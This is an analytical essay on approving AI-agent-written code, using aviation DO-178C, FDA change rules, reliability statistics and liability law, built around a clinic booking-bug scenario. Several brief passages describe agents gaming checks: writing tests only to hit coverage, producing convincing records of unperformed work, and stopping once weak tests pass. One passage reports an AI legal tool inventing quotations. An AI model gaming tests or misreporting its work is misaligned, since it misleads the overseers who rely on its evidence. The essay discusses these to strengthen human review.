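W3C also cautions that even minor changes can quickly make an evaluation done during development obsolete. The clinic can cancel a journey's result, as it would a stale approval, whenever an edit changes a page, a message or a shared control that the journey uses. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) acknowledges how hard it is to provide enough human testing for large sites that keep changing. Agents make such sites more common. The clinic needs only about 20 minutes to test two journeys with a keyboard, and it can run the script on every revision between these manual tests.

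## Approving changes to safety-critical software

A fault in software that controls an aeroplane or a drug pump may kill someone before anybody can step in, whereas a patient who can't use the clinic's calendar can still telephone. Engineers in aviation and medical devices decided decades ago that passing tests was not enough to approve a change, and their standards specify what else an approver needs.

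Aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, use guidance called DO-178C when they approve software for civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way of meeting the regulations, though companies may propose another.

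### From a request to a signature

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft maker wants to change the software for its ground spoilers, the wing panels that rise after landing to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose in flight, the aeroplane could crash. The software now raises them if the pilot has armed them and the aeroplane's weight is on its wheels. After gentle landings they rise late, because the wings still carry some of the weight. The maker wants the software to accept spinning wheels as another sign that the aeroplane has landed.

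A coding agent could add that condition in under a minute. Getting the change approved takes seven steps:

1. The team names the baseline, which is the released version it is changing. This covers the requirements, design, tests and tools as well as the code.
2. Someone writes a change request that describes the late spoilers and the behaviour the team wants.
3. The team carries out an impact analysis to find out what the change could affect and which checks it must repeat.
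4. The team updates the requirements, along with the records that link each one to its design, code and tests.
5. The team repeats the reviews and tests that the impact analysis called for, on the new version.
6. People who did not write the change check the work.
7. A named person with the authority to do so accepts the evidence for that exact version.

The clinic has counterparts to most of these steps, but not to the impact analysis. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends that this analysis cover changes to the code, tools, hardware, interfaces, configuration data and the software's safety level, as well as unmodified items that the change affects. The American aerospace industry's trade body recommends the same approach for changes to a whole aircraft (AIA, 2022).

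In the example, the change has its most important effect on the wheel-speed program, which nobody has edited. Suppose that only the brakes have used its reading until now, and that a wrong reading could at worst make a landing longer. Pilots arm the spoilers in the air, so after the change, a false report of spinning wheels could raise the spoilers before touchdown. The team now has to verify the wheel-speed program to the standard for faults that can destroy an aeroplane. A reviewer who read only the diff would see one new condition and might never think about that program.

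An impact analysis of edit 33 could also have caught the clinic's double booking. It would have listed everything that used the calendar's function, including the booking rule, which had used it since edit 22.

The company then summarises the analysis for the FAA. If the FAA chooses not to take part in the liaison process, the company can treat its objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required records. Approval can therefore depend heavily on records that the FAA has not examined closely.

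Software fixes can take years to reach aircraft. A navigation software anomaly in Boeing's 737 MAX came to light in 2024, but the fix won't arrive until 2028, according to AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026).

### How the evidence grows with the danger

DO-178C has five software levels. A separate safety assessment assigns the level according to the worst thing that a fault could cause. Each level has a number of objectives, which are statements that the company must show to be true, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". These figures come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools:

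| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Needing independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

If an objective is "with independence", someone other than the developer of the item has to verify it. Other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2 such objectives for Levels A to D. The two sets of figures differ by three at every level, probably because they count the same three objectives differently.

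*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, lists ten objectives requiring independence at Level B that concern requirements, algorithms, code and data. Three more concern whether the tests exercised enough of the program. So a second person has to check the requirements, the code and how thorough the testing was.

Level A would be poorly suited to approving 50 edits separately. Repeating all 71 objectives after each edit would require 3,550 demonstrations, 1,650 of them with independence. A team could still let an agent experiment freely and then put the net change from the baseline through the process once.

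### Coverage and a worked truth table

DO-178C defines several kinds of coverage, and the spoiler rule shows how they differ. The new rule raises the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the weight is on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. The whole rule is a decision, and each of its three parts is a condition. Eight combinations of the conditions are possible, and four of them are enough for Level A:

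| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 runs both the rule and the command that raises the spoilers, so it is enough for full *statement coverage*, which Level C requires. Adding test 2 makes the decision come out both ways, which gives the *decision coverage* required for Level B. But both tests have weight on the wheels, so a program that checked only whether the pilot had armed the spoilers would pass them both, even though it would raise armed spoilers in mid-air.

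Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 do this for arming, tests 1 and 3 for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for spinning wheels. The faulty program fails test 3 because the expected result is that the spoilers stay down. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

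MC/DC would have improved the tests for the clinic's edit 17 by requiring a third test, with a taken slot. The two existing tests gave full decision coverage, because the code allowed a move in one and refused it in the other, but both used a free slot. MC/DC would not have required a test at 23 hours, and like mutation testing, it could not have revealed the misreading of "the day before".

DO-178C also requires the team to write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code they exercise. If a tester instead reads the code and writes a test for each line that hasn't run, coverage reaches 100%, but the tests may only confirm that the code does what it already does. An agent told to "raise coverage to 100%" could easily do this, because it is the quickest way to follow the instruction.

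### Code that nobody asked for

When requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, the team has to find out why. A test may be missing, or the team may have forgotten to write down a requirement. The code may also be dead code, which no requirement calls for and which the team should remove. Deactivated code, which the team included on purpose for another version of the aircraft, can stay if the team shows that nothing can switch it on by accident.

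These rules depend on traceability. According to Rapita Systems, each system requirement that the software implements must be traceable through more detailed requirements to source code, and all source code must be traceable back to a requirement. Test cases need trace links too.

Suppose the agent that edits the spoiler rule also adds a maintenance mode that lets mechanics raise the panels on the ground. Every existing test would still pass. Under DO-178C, the team must either remove the mode or write a requirement for it. If that requirement doesn't come from the system's own requirements, the team also sends it to the safety assessors, who would presumably ask what happens if the mode comes on in flight.

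The clinic could use a simple version of this. The engineer could ask for a list that matches each of the 50 edits to a sentence in the manager's plan, then look closely at any edit without a match.

### Cars, medical devices and industrial equipment

Other industries also vary the evidence with the danger. IEC 61508 covers industrial control systems and is the parent of several more specialised standards.

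| Standard | Field | Levels, from least to most demanding | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the system must reduce a risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity of harm, exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to Class C | The injury a fault could contribute to |

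The letters are easy to misread because Level A is the most dangerous category in aviation, while Class A is the least dangerous in medicine. ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at ASIL D, and IEC 61508 does so at SIL 4. IEC 62304 sets no particular coverage measure and focuses on the development process and risk control. All three standards call for teams to analyze a change's effects before making it.

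### How the FDA treats a series of small changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer that later changes the device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is non-binding guidance on applying that rule to software.

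The manufacturer starts with the risks. It probably needs a new clearance if the change:

- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control;
- adds or alters a safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm;
- could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job.

Changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or to return a device to its cleared specification, usually don't need a new clearance. Passing tests can confirm a decision that no new clearance is needed, but if the risk assessment concludes that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to apply for one even if every test passes.

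When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and then all of them together. It should also compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, however many small changes it has made since.

Suppose the FDA cleared a drug pump that sounds an alarm 10 seconds after its line becomes blocked. To reduce false alarms, an agent makes five changes over several months, each adding three seconds to the delay. Each change looks minor compared with the previous version, but the fifth version waits 25 seconds, two and a half times as long as the cleared one. If that difference is large enough to require a new clearance, the manufacturer's application should describe the change that triggered it and the relevant smaller changes since the last clearance.

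The clinic's rule for moving its baseline guards against the same kind of drift. The FDA also points out that a changed line of code isn't necessarily a change to the device, so a manufacturer can't settle the question by counting edits. It singles out "code maintenance" and "infrastructure" changes because they can alter a device's behaviour unexpectedly, especially if the code has no clear internal boundaries. The clinic's edit 22, which only removed duplicated code, was one of these changes.

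### What failure-free testing can establish

A team might hope to avoid all this by running the software for a very long time. Suppose a program completes *n* independent trials without failing, on inputs that represent real use. If its true chance of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

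(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This kind of testing can be useful for ordinary software. If the clinic ran 30,000 realistic booking sequences without a double booking, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one sequence in 10,000 causes one. At 200 bookings a day, the clinic could still have a double booking about every 50 days. The sequences would also have to resemble what patients actually do, which is hard to know for a new feature.

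Aviation's usual target for flight controls is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

Butler and Finelli calculate an even longer period in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour. At that rate, seeing a single failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running together.

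They also considered whether a team could extrapolate from its record of fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

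In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a certain time, say a thousand hours, without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run for as long again. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

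The limit is less severe for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program has to respond only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million years. They add that this doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that teams can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this won't be practical everywhere, but warns that where it is, a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

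The FDA's guidance agrees with Butler and Finelli for most purposes. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same failure every time, so a manufacturer can't estimate their probability with traditional statistics. If the manufacturer can't estimate the overall chance of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. DO-178C likewise asks for more thorough work at higher levels because nobody can measure the failure rate directly.

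### What survives an edit

All these calculations apply to a program that doesn't change. Butler and Finelli treat every repair as producing a new program, so strictly speaking, test hours from before an edit don't count afterward. Suppose a team wants to show that its software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a far easier target than aviation's. The team needs 300,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 simulated copies could complete in 12.5 days. Repeating the trial after each of 50 edits would take 625 days, so it only makes sense to run it at the end of the chain.

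Other evidence lasts longer:

| Evidence from before the edit | What it is worth afterwards |
|---|---|
| Failure-free running time | Nothing, unless the team can show that the edit has no effect on behaviour |
| Test results | The tests usually remain valid, but the team has to run them again |
| Coverage figures | The team has to measure them again, because new code may have no tests |
| Review of a requirement | It stands if the requirement and its assumptions are the same |
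| Review of code the edit didn't touch | It stands only if the impact analysis shows that the edit can't affect that code |
| Machine-checked proof | It stands if the checker accepts it for the new code |

The impact analysis determines how much of the old evidence a team may keep. If it misses a connection, the team will keep a review or a result that no longer applies. The wheel-speed program would still have had its old approval, which was given for a use in which a wrong reading could do little harm.

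### When somebody has to vouch for the tool

A company can use almost any tool to write aircraft software if it checks everything the tool produces. If it relies on the output without checking it, it must qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool itself is dependable enough. Rapita Systems says qualification is needed when tools are used to achieve an objective "without their output being verified". A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool.

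The older DO-178B had two kinds of tool. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* describes them as development tools, which could put an error into the flight software, and verification tools, which could only fail to detect one. DO-178C has three categories and five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| Unchecked use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
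|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks something, and the team skips a further check as a result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks something, and every other check remains | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains the middle row. DO-178C relies on several verification filters, so that one may catch errors another misses. A team that drops a filter because of a tool's results has to provide more evidence about that tool. If the team can't, it can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it can claim credit only for what the tool checks directly.

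If people and qualified tools verify all the code an agent writes against the requirements, the agent needs no qualification, just as a programmer's text editor needs none. Even if the agent has been reliable so far, the team must not drop any of these checks. Dropping one would put the agent in the top row, and it is hard to see how a language model could reach TQL-1. Its developer would have to trace the model's workings to requirements, and nobody can do that for billions of learned parameters. An update to the model would also require a new impact analysis of the tool.

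An agent that writes tests can also avoid qualification if someone checks each test against its requirement. Pothon's examples of the bottom row include a tool that turns test cases into detailed test procedures, so an agent that did this unchecked would need qualification at TQL-5. The team would have to write down what the agent must do and show that it does so in the setting where they will use it.

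Reviewing code is the most awkward job to give an agent. A person can confirm a fault the agent reports by looking at the code, but can verify a report of no faults only by repeating the review. A team that wants to save that effort has to qualify the agent. The clinic's agents could be useful reviewers long before any aviation authority would let one replace a person, because a team is free to add an unqualified reviewer to the checks it already has.

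### Proof as evidence

Formal proof avoids much of the difficulty with tools. A formal proof shows mathematically that code has a stated property for every possible input, and a program can check the proof. For the spoilers, the property might be that they stay down whenever there is no weight on the wheels and the wheels aren't spinning. An agent can write both the code and the proof. The checker rejects the proof if it contains a mistake, so the team has to qualify the checker but not the agent.

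The FAA recognises DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some reviews and tests, but the company still has to test the program on the actual hardware.

AdaCore, which sells programming tools for aircraft and other critical systems, already offers a product built on this idea. Its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with formal proof in SPARK, a language designed for such proof. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show that a regulator has approved software made this way.

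A proof shows only that software has the stated property. The spoiler software could satisfy its property and still raise the spoilers in flight if the wheel sensor was wrong. In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. They recommend few interacting components that behave simply when they fail. The long functions that agents tended to produce in *SlopCodeBench* would make verification harder. A team that wants proofs should therefore decide on the software's structure and the properties to prove before the agent starts its chain of edits.

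### AI-written code under these standards

Published experiments have covered only a small part of what the standards require. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes work with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on C code that follows MISRA, a set of coding rules common in automotive software. In another project, researchers used GPT-4 to write safety-critical C and proposed an accompanying development process. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a static analysis tool to count violations of the C++ version of MISRA in code from several models.

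Those models are old, and current ones would probably do better. More importantly, following a coding standard is only one of the 71 objectives at Level A, and code that obeys every MISRA rule can still raise the spoilers at the wrong moment.

Regulators have concentrated on AI inside aircraft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA, the European aviation regulator, was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. At an event in Cologne, developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit, safety work and certification. But the existing software rules already apply to programs that an AI agent wrote and that contain no AI themselves.

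### Cheaper evidence or hollow evidence

Agents could make these procedures much stronger. Companies repeat only the checks that the impact analysis calls for, largely because repeating everything costs too much. An agent could rerun every test, measure coverage again, recheck every proof and redraft every traceability record after each change. A gap in the impact analysis would then matter less, because the agent would also repeat the checks that the analysis had wrongly left out. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-178C wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

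The danger is that agents can also produce convincing records of work that was not done. The risk is clearer when DO-178C is viewed as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a certain property such as safety. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. At Level D, its two main claims are that the software's requirements faithfully develop those of the wider system and that the finished program satisfies them. Further arguments about planning, record-keeping and quality control justify confidence in the evidence.

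Holloway and Graydon found that this argument depends critically on the integrity of the records, which it assumes are complete, consistent and unambiguous, among other things. But no objective directly requires a company to show that its requirements are complete. They also found that DO-178C seldom explains why meeting certain objectives is enough. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed on the objectives but often disagreed about the reasons for them.

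An engineer who traces a requirement to its code by hand has to read both, and may notice that they don't match. Perhaps much of the value of traceability comes from that reading. An agent can fill in the traceability table without anyone reading the requirement or the code, and the result may look better than the engineer's. Since the standard doesn't record why the table helps, it's hard to tell whether the agent's version helps as much.

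V-Model Extension's *DO-178C*, the documentation for a developer's AI tool, shows how this could happen. The AI writes the documents that the standard DO-178C requires, and scripts then audit them by searching for patterns in the text. The documentation says these scripts "inherently provide" independence because the AI doesn't generate the audits. The standard does allow tools to do the work of an independent person, but a text search can establish only that a test mentions requirement 112, not that the test would fail if the program broke that requirement. Banik found that most agent-written changes to test files had weak or no explicit oracles, which suggests that the difference matters.

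According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is a strong record, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. Holloway and Graydon make the general point that following DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Cheaper re-verification by agents wouldn't fix bad requirements.

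The two arguments apply to different kinds of evidence. A test run, coverage measurement or proof is just as good if an agent set it up, provided that a trustworthy tool produced the result and someone has checked what it was testing or proving. Teams should use agents freely for this kind of evidence. A review, impact analysis or traceability link is a written judgement, and it is useful only if whoever made it looked carefully. An agent can draft these and search for missed connections, but a person should still make the judgement wherever the standard expects one.

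A team can also test whether its checks on these records work. Before a review, someone who isn't taking part can link a requirement to an unrelated test, remove the wheel-speed program from the impact analysis, or swap two requirement numbers. If the reviewers approve the records anyway, they probably checked only that every field was filled in. The person who planted the errors should keep a list of them and correct every one before the release.

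## Deciding who answers for changes nobody read

In aviation, a named person accepts each change. Most software has no equivalent role, so a team may not discuss who is responsible for unread code until the code has hurt someone.

Suppose the clinic's engineer reads only edits 13 to 28 and approves revision 50 at 11:30. The following Tuesday, two patients arrive for the same ten o'clock appointment. The clinician sees one and sends home the other, who has an infected wound and is in hospital two days later. Edits 8, 22 and 33 together caused the double booking, and nobody had read 8 or 33.

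### Four kinds of responsibility

When the patient's family asks who was responsible, they could mean who caused the harm, who had a duty to check, who deserves blame or who has to pay. The answers often differ. If a lorry's brakes fail without warning, the driver causes the crash but may deserve no blame, and the haulage company's insurer pays. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in the 1960s.

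One reasonable allocation for the double booking is:

| | Caused the harm | Duty to check | Blame | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who set the task | In part, by requesting the change | To make the plan clear | Little | Normally none |
| Engineer who approved it | In part, by letting it through | As much as three hours allowed | Some, for skipping edit 8 | Normally none |
| Clinic as employer | Yes, by releasing it | To provide enough time and suitable tests | Most, if it knew the review was too short | Yes |
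| Agent's vendor | In part, because its agent wrote the edits | To test the agent and warn of its limits | Only if it ignored a known fault | Seldom |
| Maintainers of reused code | No | None here | None | None |

Causation is the easiest to establish but helps least in deciding who is responsible. Without the manager's request, the three edits, the approval or the noon release, the patient would have kept his appointment, so all of them are causes. The agent also helped cause the harm, but the law doesn't treat it as a person, so it can't owe anyone a duty or pay compensation.

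If the fault were in a free library that the agent had added, the maintainers would move up the table because they would have helped cause the harm. But open-source licences normally disclaim all warranties, so checking the library would still be the clinic's job.

### Who pays under the EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service from then on. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every care to prevent defects. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

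Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or online. A business that develops software for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so an EU clinic would be the manufacturer of its booking service even though an agent wrote the code. The directive makes businesses in the supply chain liable, not an employee who approves a change.

The clinic couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had read the code. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but what the manufacturer knew is irrelevant. A manufacturer is also usually not liable if the defect arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, as it did here.

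The clinic's service was already in use before 9 December, so the 1985 rules would continue to apply unless the 50 edits amounted to a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Letting patients move appointments while removing a safeguard might qualify. A long chain of edits is more likely to meet this threshold than a single edit, and nobody may notice which edit met it.

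The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| What a fault does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's infection gets worse because treatment came late | Possibly, as personal injury |
| A patient loses a morning's pay but suffers no injury | No |
| A reminder reveals a diagnosis to the wrong person | No, though data protection law may |
| A program destroys a family's only copies of their photos | Yes |
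| A program destroys a company's customer records | No |

Even the first case is uncertain, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The clinic could argue that a double booking makes the service unreliable but not unsafe.

Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but normally no later than ten years after the product went on the market. A clinic that deletes its agents' session logs after a month could therefore struggle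 to defend itself.

An engineer might hesitate to write "I have not read edits 1 to 12" if a court could later see it. The note could help a patient prove negligence. It matters less under the directive, because the clinic's liability doesn't depend on how careful the clinic was, and missing records could harm the clinic more than the note would.

It is less clear whether the agent's vendor would have to pay. The directive lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product. An AI model that runs inside the booking service would be a component. A coding agent that only wrote code for the service is harder to classify, and the directive's preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from its definition of a product. A patient could argue instead that the agent itself was a defective product.

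Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability for its defects, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for them.

### Security duties that are already in force

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers before anyone suffers harm. It applies to hardware and software on the EU market, so it would cover a company that sells a booking app, but probably not a clinic that runs one only for its own patients.

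The European Union's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and take them into account from planning to maintenance. It also requires due diligence over third-party components, including free ones, so if an agent adds a library overnight, somebody at the company has to look into it. The full text also requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

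These duties generally apply from 11 December 2027. Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) says most companies had been preparing for that date. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

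A company can send the first warning without understanding its code. By the third day, it has to describe the vulnerability in general terms and report any measures it has taken, so somebody will have to start reading the code by then if nobody has read it before.

### Negligence and contracts in the United States

In the United States, the injured patient would probably sue the clinic for negligence. He would have to show that the clinic owed him a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused his injury. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the clinic would normally pay even if the engineer was at fault.

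In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour to read edits 8, 22 and 33. If skipping them leaves a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury, the clinic saves $50 by accepting an expected loss of $500, which is negligent. Edit 48, which tidies the log messages, costs $30 to read. If the worst result is a 1% chance of an hour's repair work, the expected loss is $1, and leaving it unread is reasonable.

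Courts seldom have figures this precise, but the formula shows why the law doesn't require anyone to read every line, and why a team should be able to explain what it left out of its review.

Showing that other companies have also stopped reading their agents' code would not be enough to avoid liability. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios that could have received storm warnings, although most tugs had none either. By the same reasoning, a court might one day find a clinic negligent for not running random booking tests, since an agent can write them cheaply.

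The patient might also claim that the software was a defective product. US courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, but Morrison & Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a Florida ruling that did so for Character.AI, a chatbot app. That ruling decided only whether the lawsuit could continue. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that the court didn't limit liability to the company offering the app, which could matter to vendors of coding agents.

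Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a business that loses only money usually has to rely on its contract.

### What vendors' contracts promise

AI vendors generally supply their models' output "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking it. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms also capped the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a clinic paying $200 a month could recover at most about $2,400, however much a fault had cost it.

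Copyright is the main exception. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the output, provided they had left its filters on. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their business customers similar protection. This protection helps if an agent copies somebody's code, but not if the agent's changes cause a double booking.

The same approach is spreading to agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The new EU directive won't change that, because it makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive does stop companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. The clinic's terms of use therefore couldn't take away the patient's claim, but its contract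 with the agent's vendor could still leave the clinic to pay the full amount.

### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on who must pay for damage caused by code that an AI agent wrote and nobody read, and the closest decisions involve text rather than code.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

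*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) describes a US case from April 2026 in which a lawyer admitted that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI research tool, had invented quotations and misrepresented earlier rulings in his work on an appeal. The court removed him from the case and denied him his fee. Thomson Reuters had advertised the tool as reliable but was not named in any proceeding. The lawyer's position differs from that of someone approving code edits, because lawyers owe the court a professional duty to check what they file, and most programmers have no such duty.

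Seemann expects courts to treat software in much the same way. He imagines a company whose agents do everything and make fewer mistakes than people would. Some mistakes will still be serious, and a judge will then look for a person to hold responsible. At the trial, a developer blames the model but admits to signing off on the release. The judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you."

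Seemann's real example is Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which individual developers took some of the punishment. It is a weak precedent for unread code because James Liang, an engineer whom a US court sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017, had pleaded guilty to taking part in a deliberate fraud. An engineer who honestly approves a faulty change is far less likely to be prosecuted. But Seemann is probably right that investigators will start with whoever approved the release, since that person's name is in the records.

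### Whether anyone deserves the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they understand it well enough and can control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns for itself may be unable to predict its behaviour, so it may do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

The clinic's case fits this only in part. Nobody could have predicted the agent's three edits. But Matthias was concerned with machines that act on the world directly, and this code could do nothing until the clinic released it. Anyone could have read it during the three-hour review.

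One can reply that there is no gap, because someone chose to release unread code. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drive. This reply works if the person deciding could foresee that kind of harm and had a real alternative. The harm was foreseeable here, because double booking is the most obvious way a booking service can fail. Whether the engineer had an alternative depends on the clinic. The engineer is partly to blame if they could have left the revision unmerged for a day without penalty, but if they would have been fired for refusing, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the deadline.

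In the worse case, the approver is in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. They get the blame when the system fails, although they had little control over the system. Examples in the paper include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

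Seemann mentions a rule that could have a similar effect. In June 2026, Denmark approved Tesla's driver-assistance system on condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible.

The clinic's engineer had half the time needed to read the change and no say in the deadline, so blaming them for everything would include blame that belongs to whoever set the deadline. But the engineer did have time to read the 40 lines of edit 8. Choosing badly what to read was still a mistake, though a smaller one than setting that deadline.

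The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in 1980, the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it's hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Few people were involved in the chain of 50 edits, because one agent made them all. One person wrote a vague plan, another chose what to read, and one or more others decided that the agent could work all night unchecked and that merged code would go live at noon. Thompson proposed judging people by their own contribution, which includes failing to fix a procedure they knew was faulty. By that standard, the clinic's director may deserve more blame than the engineer, even without having seen any of the code.

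Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a test that a team can apply before anything goes wrong. They argue that people have meaningful control over an autonomous system if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or running it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

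Revision 50 fails on tracking because the agent didn't respond to the clinic's overriding reason not to give two patients the same slot. It kept working until its tests passed, and those tests couldn't detect the double-booking fault. Tests with random booking sequences would have blocked the revision without anyone reading a line, so control in this sense doesn't always require reading the code.

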